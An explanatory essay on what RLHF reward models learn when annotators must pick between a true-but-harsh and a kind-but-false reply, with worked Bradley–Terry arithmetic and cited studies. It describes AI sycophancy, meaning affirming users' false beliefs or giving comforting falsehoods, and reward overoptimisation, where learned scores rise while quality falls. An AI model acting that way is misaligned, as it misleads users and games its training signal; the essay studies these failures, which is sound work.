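# What reward models learn from forced choices between honest and kind replies

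## The forced choice and the model fitted to it

Developers of chat assistants train them partly on comparisons. An annotator, who may be a paid worker, an ordinary user or another AI model, reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to many thousands of these picks. The model gives any reply a single score meant to predict how well annotators would like it. The developers then adjust the assistant, called the policy, so that its replies score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

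In some comparisons, one reply is true but unkind, the other is kind but untrue, and the annotator has to choose between them. It is not clear what a reward model learns from these choices, though people naturally read them as votes on how much honesty matters. The policy trained with that reward model will also write replies that no annotator ever compared.

Suppose a user pastes the first chapter of a novel into a chat and asks whether it is ready to send to literary agents. It isn't ready, because nothing happens until page nine. Here are four replies an assistant could give.

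| | Kind | Harsh |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Not yet, and I know that's hard to hear after so much work. Nothing happens until page nine, and many agents will stop before then. Try opening with the quarrel on the stairs, which is the best scene you have." | "No. Nothing happens until page nine and it's a slog getting there. An agent would bin it." |
| False | "Yes, it's ready! You should be so proud of this. Send it out today, agents are going to love it." | "It's ready. Stop dithering and send it, and stop asking strangers to hold your hand." |

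An honest-or-kind pair contains only a true, harsh reply and a false, kind one. The annotator never sees a reply that is both true and kind, which is what a good editor would try to write. Calling the false reply "kind" is also too generous, because kindness covers a person's interests as well as their feelings. A writer who acts on the false reply will feel fine only until their work is rejected.

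People who can choose their own words often compromise between honesty and kindness, which a forced choice between an honest reply and a kind one doesn't allow. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants chose what a speaker would say about someone's cake, poem or presentation. Those trying to be both informative and kind tended to choose indirect remarks, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing".

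Recording the choice loses more information. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert compares the screens on which annotators enter their judgements. Some allow a tie. The eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude had no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one reply. With either design, almost everyone who trains on such data first reduces each comparison to "chosen" and "rejected". The resulting record is the same whether an annotator disliked both replies to the novelist or thought the winner was perfect.

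### From a choice to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with one small layer added, which outputs a single number at the end of the reply. Write r(A) for the score of reply A to a given message. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices annotators actually made come out as probable, and it does so by lowering a loss on each pair, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, derives from the formula above:

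loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the annotator picks the true, harsh reply to the novelist, and the network initially scores that reply 0.2 and the false, kind one 0.7. The gap is −0.5, so the network gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. The training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal force, in proportion to 0.62, the probability the network had given to the opposite choice. After more training, the scores might be 1.4 and −0.6. The gap is then 2, the loss has dropped to 0.13, and the push has weakened to 0.12. If the annotator had picked the false, kind reply, the same calculation would have pushed its score up and the true reply's score down.

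Annotators will not all agree. If seven in ten choose the true, harsh reply, the loss is lowest when the model scores that reply log(7/3), or about 0.85, points higher than the kind one. This gap reflects only the share of annotators who chose each reply, not their reasons.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains in its account of reward models, the loss therefore carries no information about whether a reply is good in absolute terms. This hardly matters when one of the two replies is decent. In an honest-or-kind pair, both replies are poor, but training still raises the score of the one chosen.

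The label also applies to the whole reply. According to Lambert, a single score has to compress helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture. The loss has no term for which of these determined the choice, and several different rules can fit the same choices equally well.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N replies, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment that used the preference model (another name for a reward model) from Claude 2's training to select from as many as 32 replies. The effects on sycophancy were mixed.

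Developers can also change the policy itself. They may collect the winning replies and use them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies without comparing them to worse ones. Or they may use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over replies have drifted, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because the score only approximates quality. *Lecture 9*, also from Lambert's course, describes how, under heavy optimisation, the learned score keeps rising while quality, as judged by a more trusted measure, peaks and then falls.

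Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it a standard alternative for models with downloadable weights. DPO uses the same pairs, so any question they leave unsettled for a reward model is also unsettled for DPO.

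All these methods extend to replies that annotators never saw. If the policy drafts sixteen answers to the novelist, some will be gentle and accurate, some gushing and some evasive, and few will closely resemble either reply in the original pair. Which one wins depends on how the network scores kinds of reply for which it had no labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats learning the reward and optimising against it as separate stages, and proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the high-scoring ones the starting policy already produces. A small bias in the scores can therefore have a considerable effect, depending on what the policy tends to write.

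### Four things that change at once

The true, harsh reply and the false, kind one differ in truth, kindness, warmth of tone and agreement with the user. People conflate these four qualities in everyday conversation and in much of the research.

A reply is true if what it asserts is correct, but strictly speaking it is honest only if the speaker believes it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) put models under pressure to lie and found none that was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, although the most capable ones tended to get over 70% of the facts right without the pressure. Annotators cannot see what a model believes, so in an honest-or-kind pair "honest" has to mean true, or at least true as far as the annotator can tell. This is a limitation for the novelist's question, since an annotator who skims the chapter may not know whether it is ready.

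Warmth means the tone markers that make a reply sound friendly, such as sympathy, reassurance and informal wording. Kindness can also show in the content. The advice to open with the quarrel on the stairs is kind even without the sympathetic phrases, because it helps the writer get what they want. "You should be so proud of this" is warm but doesn't help the writer improve the chapter.

Agreement means siding with the user's claim or, here, with the answer the user is clearly hoping for. Whether it is a fault depends on validity, meaning whether the user is right. If the chapter had been good, "yes, it's ready" would have been the true reply. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses arithmetic as an example, classing a model's echo of a user's belief that 18 − 12 = 5 as sycophantic agreement and its echo of a correct answer as genuine agreement. It counts exaggerated praise of the user separately,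 whether the sum is right or wrong.

Researchers can change how much an assistant agrees with users without changing its tone, at least in the instructions they give it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an assistant designed to support users' views with one designed to stay neutral and, in two of its studies, a third designed to challenge them. All had the same instructions on tone and style.

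Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or praising a user where the facts or the situation do not warrant it. The false, kind reply does all three, whereas the true, kind reply is sympathetic without doing any of them. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy in personal advice differently, as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the positive self-image a person wants to maintain in a conversation. Two of the five behaviours it measures concern wording: reassurance without critique, and hedged or indirect language. The other three concern substance, such as accepting a faulty premise or endorsing bad conduct. Under this scheme, a model could be marked down for hedging even if its reply were entirely accurate.

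In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts and found the same uncertainty about tone. On a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), the experts rated unwarranted praise of the user 1.74 on average. They rated deference conveyed only through tone or the avoidance of critique 0.21, close to neutral, and individual experts disagreed widely. So when a study reports that training raised or lowered sycophancy, it matters a lot whether the study measured false content or soft wording.

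Bluntness is stating unwelcome content without softening it, whether or not softening would make the reply less truthful. The true, harsh reply is blunt, but it gives the novelist no more accurate information than the true, kind reply does. The false, harsh reply is rude but not blunt in this sense, because its news is welcome.

### What the reward model might learn

One prediction is that a reward model fitted to pairs of honest and kind replies will learn to reward comforting falsehoods. Another is that it will learn to favour a warm tone and little else. If annotators mostly choose the honest reply, the model might instead learn to reward harshness as well as truth. The optimistic prediction is that the comparisons do less harm than feared, because the model learns to weigh truth and kindness by situation, much as a thoughtful annotator would.

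Whether annotators favor honest or kind replies is uncertain. In a psychology study covered in Nautilus' *When Liars Are Perceived as More Moral*, participants judged people who gave feedback to cooks. Most rated those who lied to one cook, Amy, as more moral than those who told her the awful truth. Rating a stranger's morality is quite different from picking the better chatbot reply, but the result counts against assuming that annotators prefer honesty by default.

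No published study appears to have trained a reward model on honest-or-kind pairs alone, so the evidence for each prediction has to come from related studies. The large open preference datasets are only loosely related. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes four of them, ranging from HelpSteer2, with 7,000 human-labelled pairs, to the Tülu 3 mixture, with 270,000 pairs that an AI judge rated on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Honesty is one of several criteria there, and it seldom conflicts with kindness. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) drew 57,300 "honesty" pairs from UltraFeedback, another of the four, but these contrast admitting uncertainty with overstating confidence. A model could learn that distinction and still prefer a kind reply to an honest one.

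Murthy and colleagues ran the closest study. They trained models on general preference data but tested them on choices between honesty and kindness. They ran all eight combinations of two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods, one of which was DPO. At intervals during training, they gave each model the cake-and-poem scenarios and estimated how much weight its choices put on conveying the true rating, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. The base model seemed to matter more than the preference dataset. This is some reason to doubt that a modest batch of honest-or-kind pairs would determine a model's values by itself, but the evidence is weak because neither dataset was designed to pit truth against kindness.

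Other related studies isolate one ingredient. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used DPO on 1,000 pairs built from trivia questions, in which the chosen reply corrected users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right. These pairs vary agreement and truth but leave out kindness. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to make models warmer, and error rates rose by 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points across four question sets. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) ran controls on the same data and attributed much of the damage from one such fine-tuning run to the change in training data, and less to the warm rewriting. This kind of supervised fine-tuning never compares a warm falsehood with a cold truth, so even an unconfounded result would not show what a reward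 model learns when annotators have to choose between the two.

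## Why the same labels fit several rules

The predictions differ in how much a reward model adds to a reply's score for being true and how much it adds for being warm. Honest-or-kind pairs measure only the difference between these two amounts.

### One equation for two weights

Suppose a reward model scores a reply as

r = a × truth + b × warmth

where truth is 1 for a true reply and 0 for a false one, and warmth is 1 for a warm reply and 0 for a harsh one. The novelist's true, harsh reply then scores a, and the false, kind reply scores b. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

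P(annotator picks the honest reply) = σ(a − b)

Every honest-or-kind pair has this form, whatever the user's message. If 70% of annotators pick the kind reply, the best fit has a − b = log(3/7), or about −0.85. Any two weights with that gap fit the labels equally well, with an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible when every pair splits 70 to 30. All such weights also predict new honest-or-kind pairs with the same accuracy.

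A model could reach this gap by rewarding warmth and ignoring truth (a = 0, b = 0.85). It could also ignore warmth and penalise truth (a = −0.85, b = 0), which in effect rewards falsehood. Or it could reward both, but warmth somewhat more (a = 1, b = 1.85).

These rules give different results only on pairs that the annotators never saw. When a true, kind reply is compared with a false, kind one, the kindness terms cancel and the true reply wins with probability σ(a). When it is compared with a true, harsh reply, the truth terms cancel and the kind reply wins with probability σ(b). The same reasoning applies if 70% of annotators pick the honest reply, which makes the gap +0.85.

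| Annotators' choices | Rule that fits them | (a, b) | True-kind beats false-kind | True-kind beats true-harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% kind | Warmth only | (0, 0.85) | 50% | 70% |
| 70% kind | Taste for falsehood | (−0.85, 0) | 30% | 50% |
| 70% kind | Both valued | (1, 1.85) | 73% | 86% |
| 70% honest | Truth only | (0.85, 0) | 70% | 50% |
| 70% honest | Dislike of warmth | (0, −0.85) | 50% | 30% |
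| 70% honest | Both valued | (1.85, 1) | 86% | 73% |

If the model rewards both honesty and warmth, the gentle, accurate reply to the novelist gets the highest score of the four. If it rewards falsehood, that reply ties for last place with the harsh truth, and "It's ready. Stop dithering" scores as well as the gushing reply. If it penalizes warmth, a rude falsehood scores the same as a rude truth, so a policy trained on the scores gains nothing by telling the truth, even though most annotators chose honesty.

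The table could have infinitely many rows, because adding the same number to both weights doesn't change any prediction about honest-or-kind pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general condition that Bradley–Terry scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. No comparison in an honest-or-kind dataset connects the true, kind reply to the other three.

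Collecting more of these labels does not help. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse a milder version of the problem, in which a feature that should not matter, such as politeness, tends to accompany one that should. They prove that preference training will generally put some weight on the irrelevant feature, and that more comparisons from the same source do not remove that weight. Their proof assumes that the features vary separately at least some of the time, so that one set of weights fits best. In honest-or-kind pairs the features never vary separately, so even a million pairs would give a precise estimate of a − b but no information about a + b. Their theory also assumes that annotators do not care about the irrelevant feature, but annotators may well care about warmth, in which case it is not even clear what the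 right weight for warmth is.

Features of real replies vary by degree instead of being only zero or one, which makes the rules a little easier to tell apart. Suppose the kind reply is warmer by 0.9 units in half the pairs and by 1.1 units in the other half. The warmth-only rule predicts that the kind reply wins 68% of the time in the first half and 72% in the second, while a rule that favors only falsehood predicts 70% in both. Telling these rules apart with the usual statistical confidence takes about 2,600 labels in each half, and nothing else about the replies can change along with their warmth.

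### Agreement as a third unknown

The two replies usually differ in more than honesty and kindness. The false, kind reply also gives the novelist the answer they were hoping for. If agreement with the user has its own weight, c, the pairs determine only a − b − c. When 70% choose the kind reply, a model that rewards only agreement (c = 0.85) fits as well as any rule in the table.

The table's two comparisons cannot distinguish a rule that favors agreement with the user from one that favors falsehood. Both rules give the true, kind reply a 30% chance against the false, kind one and a 50% chance against the true, harsh one. They give different results only when the user is right. If the chapter is ready and both replies are equally warm, the rule that favors agreement gives the true "yes" a 70% chance against a false "no", while the rule that favors falsehood gives it 30%. Any test of what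 the reward model has learned therefore has to vary whether the user is right, as well as the truth and tone of the replies.

Moya and colleagues note that length and formatting can also correlate with the labels. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists an agreeable tone among the features that reward models exploit. Each such feature adds another possible explanation for the labels without adding data to distinguish it from the others.

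Kindness may also have more than one motive. When Murthy and colleagues told commercial models to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback, the models' choices were consistent with a high weight on appearing kind and low weights on both the listener's feelings and the facts. The researchers suggest this pattern is a sign of sycophancy, but they have not yet tested that on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic. An annotator's vote for the kind reply is equally consistent with wanting to comfort someone and wanting to appear kind.

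### Annotators who disagree, and annotators who don't check

So far the 70% has described annotators who all share the same preference. Suppose instead that half the annotators always pick the honest reply and half always pick the kind one. The pooled labels split evenly and a − b comes out as zero, just as it would if every annotator tossed a coin.

These two crowds would react very differently to a reply that was both true and kind. Against the false, kind reply, the honesty-first annotators would always choose it and the kindness-first annotators would split evenly, so it would win 75% of the time overall. It would also beat the true, harsh reply 75% of the time, because the two groups would swap roles. The coin-tossers would choose it 50% of the time in both comparisons. The divided crowd therefore clearly prefers the true, kind reply, but a dataset of forced choices never includes it.

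Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the standard they had in mind. They prove that if annotators compare every pair of alternatives, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the alternatives by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of contests each one wins. By that rule the divided crowd would put the true, kind reply first, with 83% of its contests won, so pooling the annotators' labels does less damage here than the missing comparisons do.

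Borda count takes little account of how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to rank that information low, although it matters a great deal to the minority who need it. A reward model could likewise rank comforting falsehoods high if most users enjoy them and only a few are harmed by acting on them. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each alternative from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

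Researchers tested this idea on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged helpfulness in one half and harmlessness in the other. They trained reward models that output a range of scores for each reply, then measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text could account for. In one version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that mixing two standards left a detectable trace. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture also preferred the unsafe reply for 25% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 4% for one trained on harmlessness alone.

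A mixture of honesty-first and kindness-first annotators might produce a similar pattern in the labels, but it would be harder to detect when every pair poses the same dilemma. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both the average score of a reply and the spread around it. For example, multiplying the averages and the spreads by ten leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) finds that pairwise choices also cannot show how people's preferences for different options are correlated, but asking people to pick the best of three can.

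Annotators may also share a preference for honesty and fail to act on it. It takes a second to see that a reply is friendly, and rather longer to read a chapter and decide whether it is ready for agents. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of a choice as

default tendency + attention × difference in value

Suppose annotators who read the chapter closely would favour the honest reply by two points of log-odds, and so choose it 88% of the time. If they skim, with attention of only 0.05, those two points shrink to 0.1. A default pull of 0.95 towards friendly wording then brings the log-odds to −0.85, and 70% of them pick the kind reply. Annotators who read every word and preferred comfort could produce the same labels. Xing proves that choice data cannot in general separate values from attention and default tendencies. A near-even split may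 mean that two replies are about equally good, or that the difference between them is large but hard to see.

### Which rule training tends to pick

Many sets of weights fit the labels, but training ends with one of them, and in the two-weight model we can work out which. In each honest-or-kind pair, the honest reply has one more unit of truth and the kind reply has one more unit of warmth, so each training step changes a and b by equal and opposite amounts. The sum a + b therefore keeps its starting value, while the labels determine the difference between a and b.

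The same labels can train a model to prefer either a true, kind reply or a false, kind one, depending on its starting weights. If both weights start at zero and 70% of annotators choose the kind reply, training ends with a weight of −0.42 on honesty and 0.42 on kindness. The model then penalizes honesty as much as it rewards kindness, and the true, kind reply has a 40% chance of beating the false, kind one. If both weights start at 1, the same labels produce weights of 0.58 and 1.42, and the true, kind reply wins 64% of the time.

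The result also depends on how easily the network detects each feature. It can recognise the warmth of "You should be so proud of this" from the words alone, but to judge whether "it's ready" is true, it has to assess the chapter. Suppose the signal for warmth inside the network is three times as strong as the signal for truth. The warmth weight then gets updates three times as large, and each unit of that weight changes the score three times as much, so warmth accounts for nine tenths of the gap. Starting from zero, the weights end at about (−0.08, 0.76), which is close to the warmth-only rule. If 70% choose the honest reply instead, they end at about (0.08, −0.76), which is close to a rule that only penalises warmth.

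Experiments on real language models suggest that they often learn the easy feature, but not always. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant clues in training data, such as a date that appeared in correct answers but not in incorrect ones. They varied the share of affected examples from 10% to 90% and trained models of three sizes with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and another preference method. On questions about a document, models trained with the preference methods typically scored 30 to 34%, against 40 to 48% for supervised fine-tuning. On arithmetic problems the preference methods did better, and their accuracy held steady or rose slightly as the clue became more common. These experiments measured the answers that policies wrote, so they are only indirect evidence of how a reward model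 would score an unfamiliar reply, but they do count against assuming that a network will rely on warm wording just because it is easy to detect.

The starting point matters in practice too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Llama and Gemma, the open language models from Meta and Google. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave to every word in its vocabulary. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models had the same leanings.

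To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical preference data and settings. In the run they followed most closely, with about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from the others after that many. These results show that a developer can change a reward model's values by changing only the base model. However, the evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, and a reward model that scores the word "love" highly does not necessarily prefer comforting lies.

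Murthy and colleagues found a similar pattern in policies, on questions closer to the novelist's. After training, Qwen-based models put more weight on conveying the true rating than Llama-based ones did. As expected, models put more weight on information when trained on UltraFeedback, whose criteria include truthfulness, than when trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but the two bases still did not converge.

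The starting weights in the two-weight model are only a rough stand-in for such leanings. A reward model's scoring layer starts untrained, so the model inherits a way of representing replies and only indirectly a ranking of them. The analogy is closer for DPO, where training adds to the policy's existing tendencies. In either case, an honest-or-kind dataset is poorly suited to overriding an inherited leaning. General preference data is better suited because it contains some pairs in which truth and warmth vary separately, so training on it can adjust each weight individually.

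Chance also affects what a reward model learns. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each, again changing only the seed. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, the largest models averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new replies, they picked different winners more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. The models were small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, but the disagreement was present at all three sizes.

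Researchers call a training process underspecified when it produces models that perform alike on familiar data and differently elsewhere. One response is to train several reward models and trust them only where they agree. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging the models' scores helped, but it left the errors that all the models shared, such as scoring formulaic answers too highly. Five reward models might likewise all score the gushing reply above the gentle, accurate one. Their agreement could reflect something in the labels, or it could arise because warmth was easier for all five to detect than truth.

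### Interactions and weights that change with the prompt

Giving each feature a single fixed weight is a simplification, and without it even more rules fit the same labels. People may value truth and kindness differently when the two appear together. Some find sympathy patronising when it comes with bad news, while others think kindness only counts when it is sincere. We can allow for this by adding a term d to the score of any reply that is both true and kind. No reply in an honest-or-kind pair is both, so d doesn't affect the fit, but it does change the predictions for other pairs. If d is −2 in the rule that values both qualities when 70% choose the kind reply, the true, kind reply's chance against the false, kind one falls from 73% to 27%, and its chance against the true, harsh one falls from 86% to 46%. Even with data that let us estimate a and b separately, we couldn't estimate d unless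 some replies were both true and kind. Adding pairs of equally good replies that differ only in tone, as in *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), would supply some of the missing comparisons.

The weights can also depend on the message. Suppose 90% of annotators choose the honest reply when a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, but only 30% do when a user shares a poem written for fun. A reward model receives the message along with the reply, so it can learn both rates, which seems to fit the optimistic prediction.

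The labels still determine only one gap for each kind of message, 2.2 for the medicines and −0.85 for the poem. The model may have learned that warmth always adds 0.85 to the reward, and that truth adds 3.05 when health is at stake and nothing otherwise. Or it may have learned only that replies about poems should sound warm and replies about medicines should sound cold, and nothing about truth. Both rules reproduce the annotators' choices exactly. But when a warm, accurate answer about the medicines competes with a warm, dangerous one, the accurate answer wins 95% of the time under the first rule and 50% under the second.

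## The case that it learns to reward comforting falsehood

Suppose seven in ten annotators pick the gushing reply to the novelist. On the most pessimistic prediction, the reward model learns from such choices to score agreement highly whether or not the user is right, and a policy trained on its scores agrees with users far more often than the annotators' seven-to-three preference would suggest. If the next user asks about a lump under the skin, a comforting falsehood could do more harm than a rejected manuscript.

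The case depends on three steps: people choose the kind untruth often enough, the reward model generalises from those choices to agreement in general, and optimisation enlarges the resulting difference in scores. Researchers have found evidence for each step, but not from pairs of honest and kind replies.

### Curt truths and persuasive falsehoods

The closest early experiment is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They then scored possible replies with the preference model used to train Claude 2. A sycophantic reply that argued for the misconception scored higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a more helpful correction,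 but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it still scored higher 45% of the time.

The wording of the replies probably explains much of the difference. The plain corrections were single sentences: "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", "I don't think that's right" and "That seems wrong to me". The helpful corrections were paragraphs in which a language model explained why the belief was wrong. For the sycophantic replies, the researchers told the same language model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 replies, and kept the one that scored highest under the preference model used in its training. The 95% figure therefore comes from comparing one-sentence denials, which gave neither a reason nor the right answer, with replies selected from thousands of attempts at persuasion.

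The 95% covers all 266 misconceptions and the 45% only the 33 hardest, but the helpful correction's fuller wording helped even on the hardest ones. The plain correction won on 5% of all the misconceptions, or about 13. Even if all 13 were among the 33 hardest, the helpful correction won on more of those, about 18.

Anyone building honest-or-kind pairs should worry about pairing a curt true reply with a well-developed false one. Annotators then have a good reason to choose the false reply because it engages with the question, regardless of honesty or kindness. A rule that rewards agreement would fit their choices as well as one that rewards engagement.

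The experiment differs from the novelist's dilemma, and it is better evidence about agreement than about kindness. The one-line denials were mild, not harsh, and a paragraph arguing that vaccines are dangerous agrees with the user without comforting them much.

Sharma and colleagues also asked crowd-workers, five per pair, to choose between the sycophantic replies and the helpful corrections without looking anything up. The workers mostly chose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery is unlikely to explain their mistakes, because the replies endorsed other people's beliefs. They may have found the sycophantic replies convincing or already shared the misconception. Either way, collecting more labels from non-experts would not reliably fix the problem.

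The result of another of their tests is harder to explain by curt wording. The researchers drew 4,096 replies to each misconception from the model with deceptive instructions, and some of these replies told the truth anyway. A judge that always picked a truthful reply when there was one would have picked sycophantic replies to about 25% of the hardest misconceptions. Claude 2's preference model picked them for about 75%, so it passed over an available truthful reply for about half of them. When the researchers put a request for factual accuracy at the start of the conversation, the preference model picked truthful replies more often, so it must have been able to detect some of the falsehoods it was rewarding.

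Some of this may come from the human preference data. The researchers took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the human choices, which could estimate a weight for each feature because the features vary separately in ordinary data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply people preferred, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. When the user is wrong, a reply that agrees is therefore more likely to win because it agrees and less likely because it is false, and the regression doesn't show which effect is larger.

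A positive weight on agreement also does not determine how a policy will change. Selecting drafts with Claude 2's preference model made replies less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but Claude 2 repeated such mistakes more often over the course of its reinforcement learning.

### How optimisation enlarges a preference for agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, works out when optimisation makes a policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user is wrong, and sort the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model has a known ideal solution:

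new probability of a reply = starting probability × e^(k × score) / Z

Here k is the optimisation pressure, equal to 1/β in the earlier formula, so a weaker penalty means a larger k. Z is the average of e^(k × score) over the replies the starting policy writes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. It follows that

change in the share of agreeing replies = Cov(agreement, e^(k × score)) / Z

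where agreement is 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. The covariance, again over the starting policy's replies, is positive if agreeing replies tend to have larger values of e^(k × score) than corrections do. In that case optimisation increases sycophancy, and otherwise it doesn't.

Suppose 30% of a policy's drafts tell the novelist that the chapter is ready, and the reward model scores each of them 0.85 higher than any correction. We would expect that gap if 70% of annotators chose the kind reply and the model learned to reward agreement. With k = 1, optimisation raises the share of agreeing replies from 30% to 50%. With k = 2 the share reaches 70%, and with k = 4 it reaches 93%. A policy optimised that strongly would give the honest reply only 7% of the time, even though 30% of annotators preferred it.

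Best-of-N selection can have an even worse effect, because it uses only the ranking of the drafts. If every agreeing draft scores even slightly higher than every correction, the user gets a correction only when all N drafts are corrections. With four drafts, 76% of users would hear that the chapter is ready, and with sixteen, 99.7% would.

The effect also depends on the starting policy. If only 1% of its drafts had agreed with the novelist, reinforcement learning with k = 2 would have raised the share to only 5%. The covariance also depends on which agreeing replies and which corrections the policy tends to write, so the same reward model can make one policy agree more often and another less often. This may be why Claude 2's preference model had opposite effects on the misattributed poems in the selection experiment and in reinforcement learning, which used different starting policies.

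The result also depends heavily on what the reward model has learned from the labels. Suppose all the agreeing drafts are warm, half the corrections are warm and the rest harsh, and the model rewards only warmth. With k = 2, the agreeing share rises from 30% to 42%, not 70%, because warm corrections are rewarded as much as warm falsehoods.

Under light optimisation, e^(k × score) is close to 1 + k × score, so sycophancy rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. Under heavy optimisation, a few exceptional replies can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the best 5% score 5. Corrections average only 0.25, so light optimisation favours agreement, but by k = 1 the best corrections carry enough weight that optimisation favours the truth.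 The reverse can also happen if the reward model gives very high scores to some rare kind of flattery.

### Which comparisons create the gap

Optimisation enlarges a gap that the reward model already has. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain this gap by looking at mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Only mixed pairs can create the gap, because comparing two agreeing replies raises one score as much as it lowers the other, so agreeing replies score no higher as a group. The same is true of comparing two corrections.

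For each mixed pair, we can take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing reply, then average over the mixed pairs that the starting policy would produce. This average equals the mean reward gap if the annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and there is enough data. The average can be positive even if annotators don't favour one side of a debate. If they favour whichever side the user took, the model can learn to reward agreement from a dataset with users on both sides of every question.

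The pessimistic prediction is strongest here because every honest-or-kind pair is a mixed pair, as long as the kind falsehood is what the user hopes to hear. Honesty and kindness seldom conflict in general preference data, so even a modest batch of these pairs could supply a large share of the comparisons that set the gap.

However, the relevant average covers replies the policy would actually write, and honest-or-kind pairs contain only harsh corrections. A low score for "An agent would bin it" has little effect if the policy never writes anything like that. The prediction holds only if the reward model also gives gentle corrections low scores, and the labels don't determine whether it will.

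Averaging log-odds can also give a different result from counting wins. Suppose agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, except that one agreeing reply in ten is so reckless that it loses 99% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons. But each ordinary agreeing reply contributes log-odds of 0.41 and each reckless one contributes −4.6, so the average is −0.09 and light optimisation reduces sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority for agreement short of unanimity.

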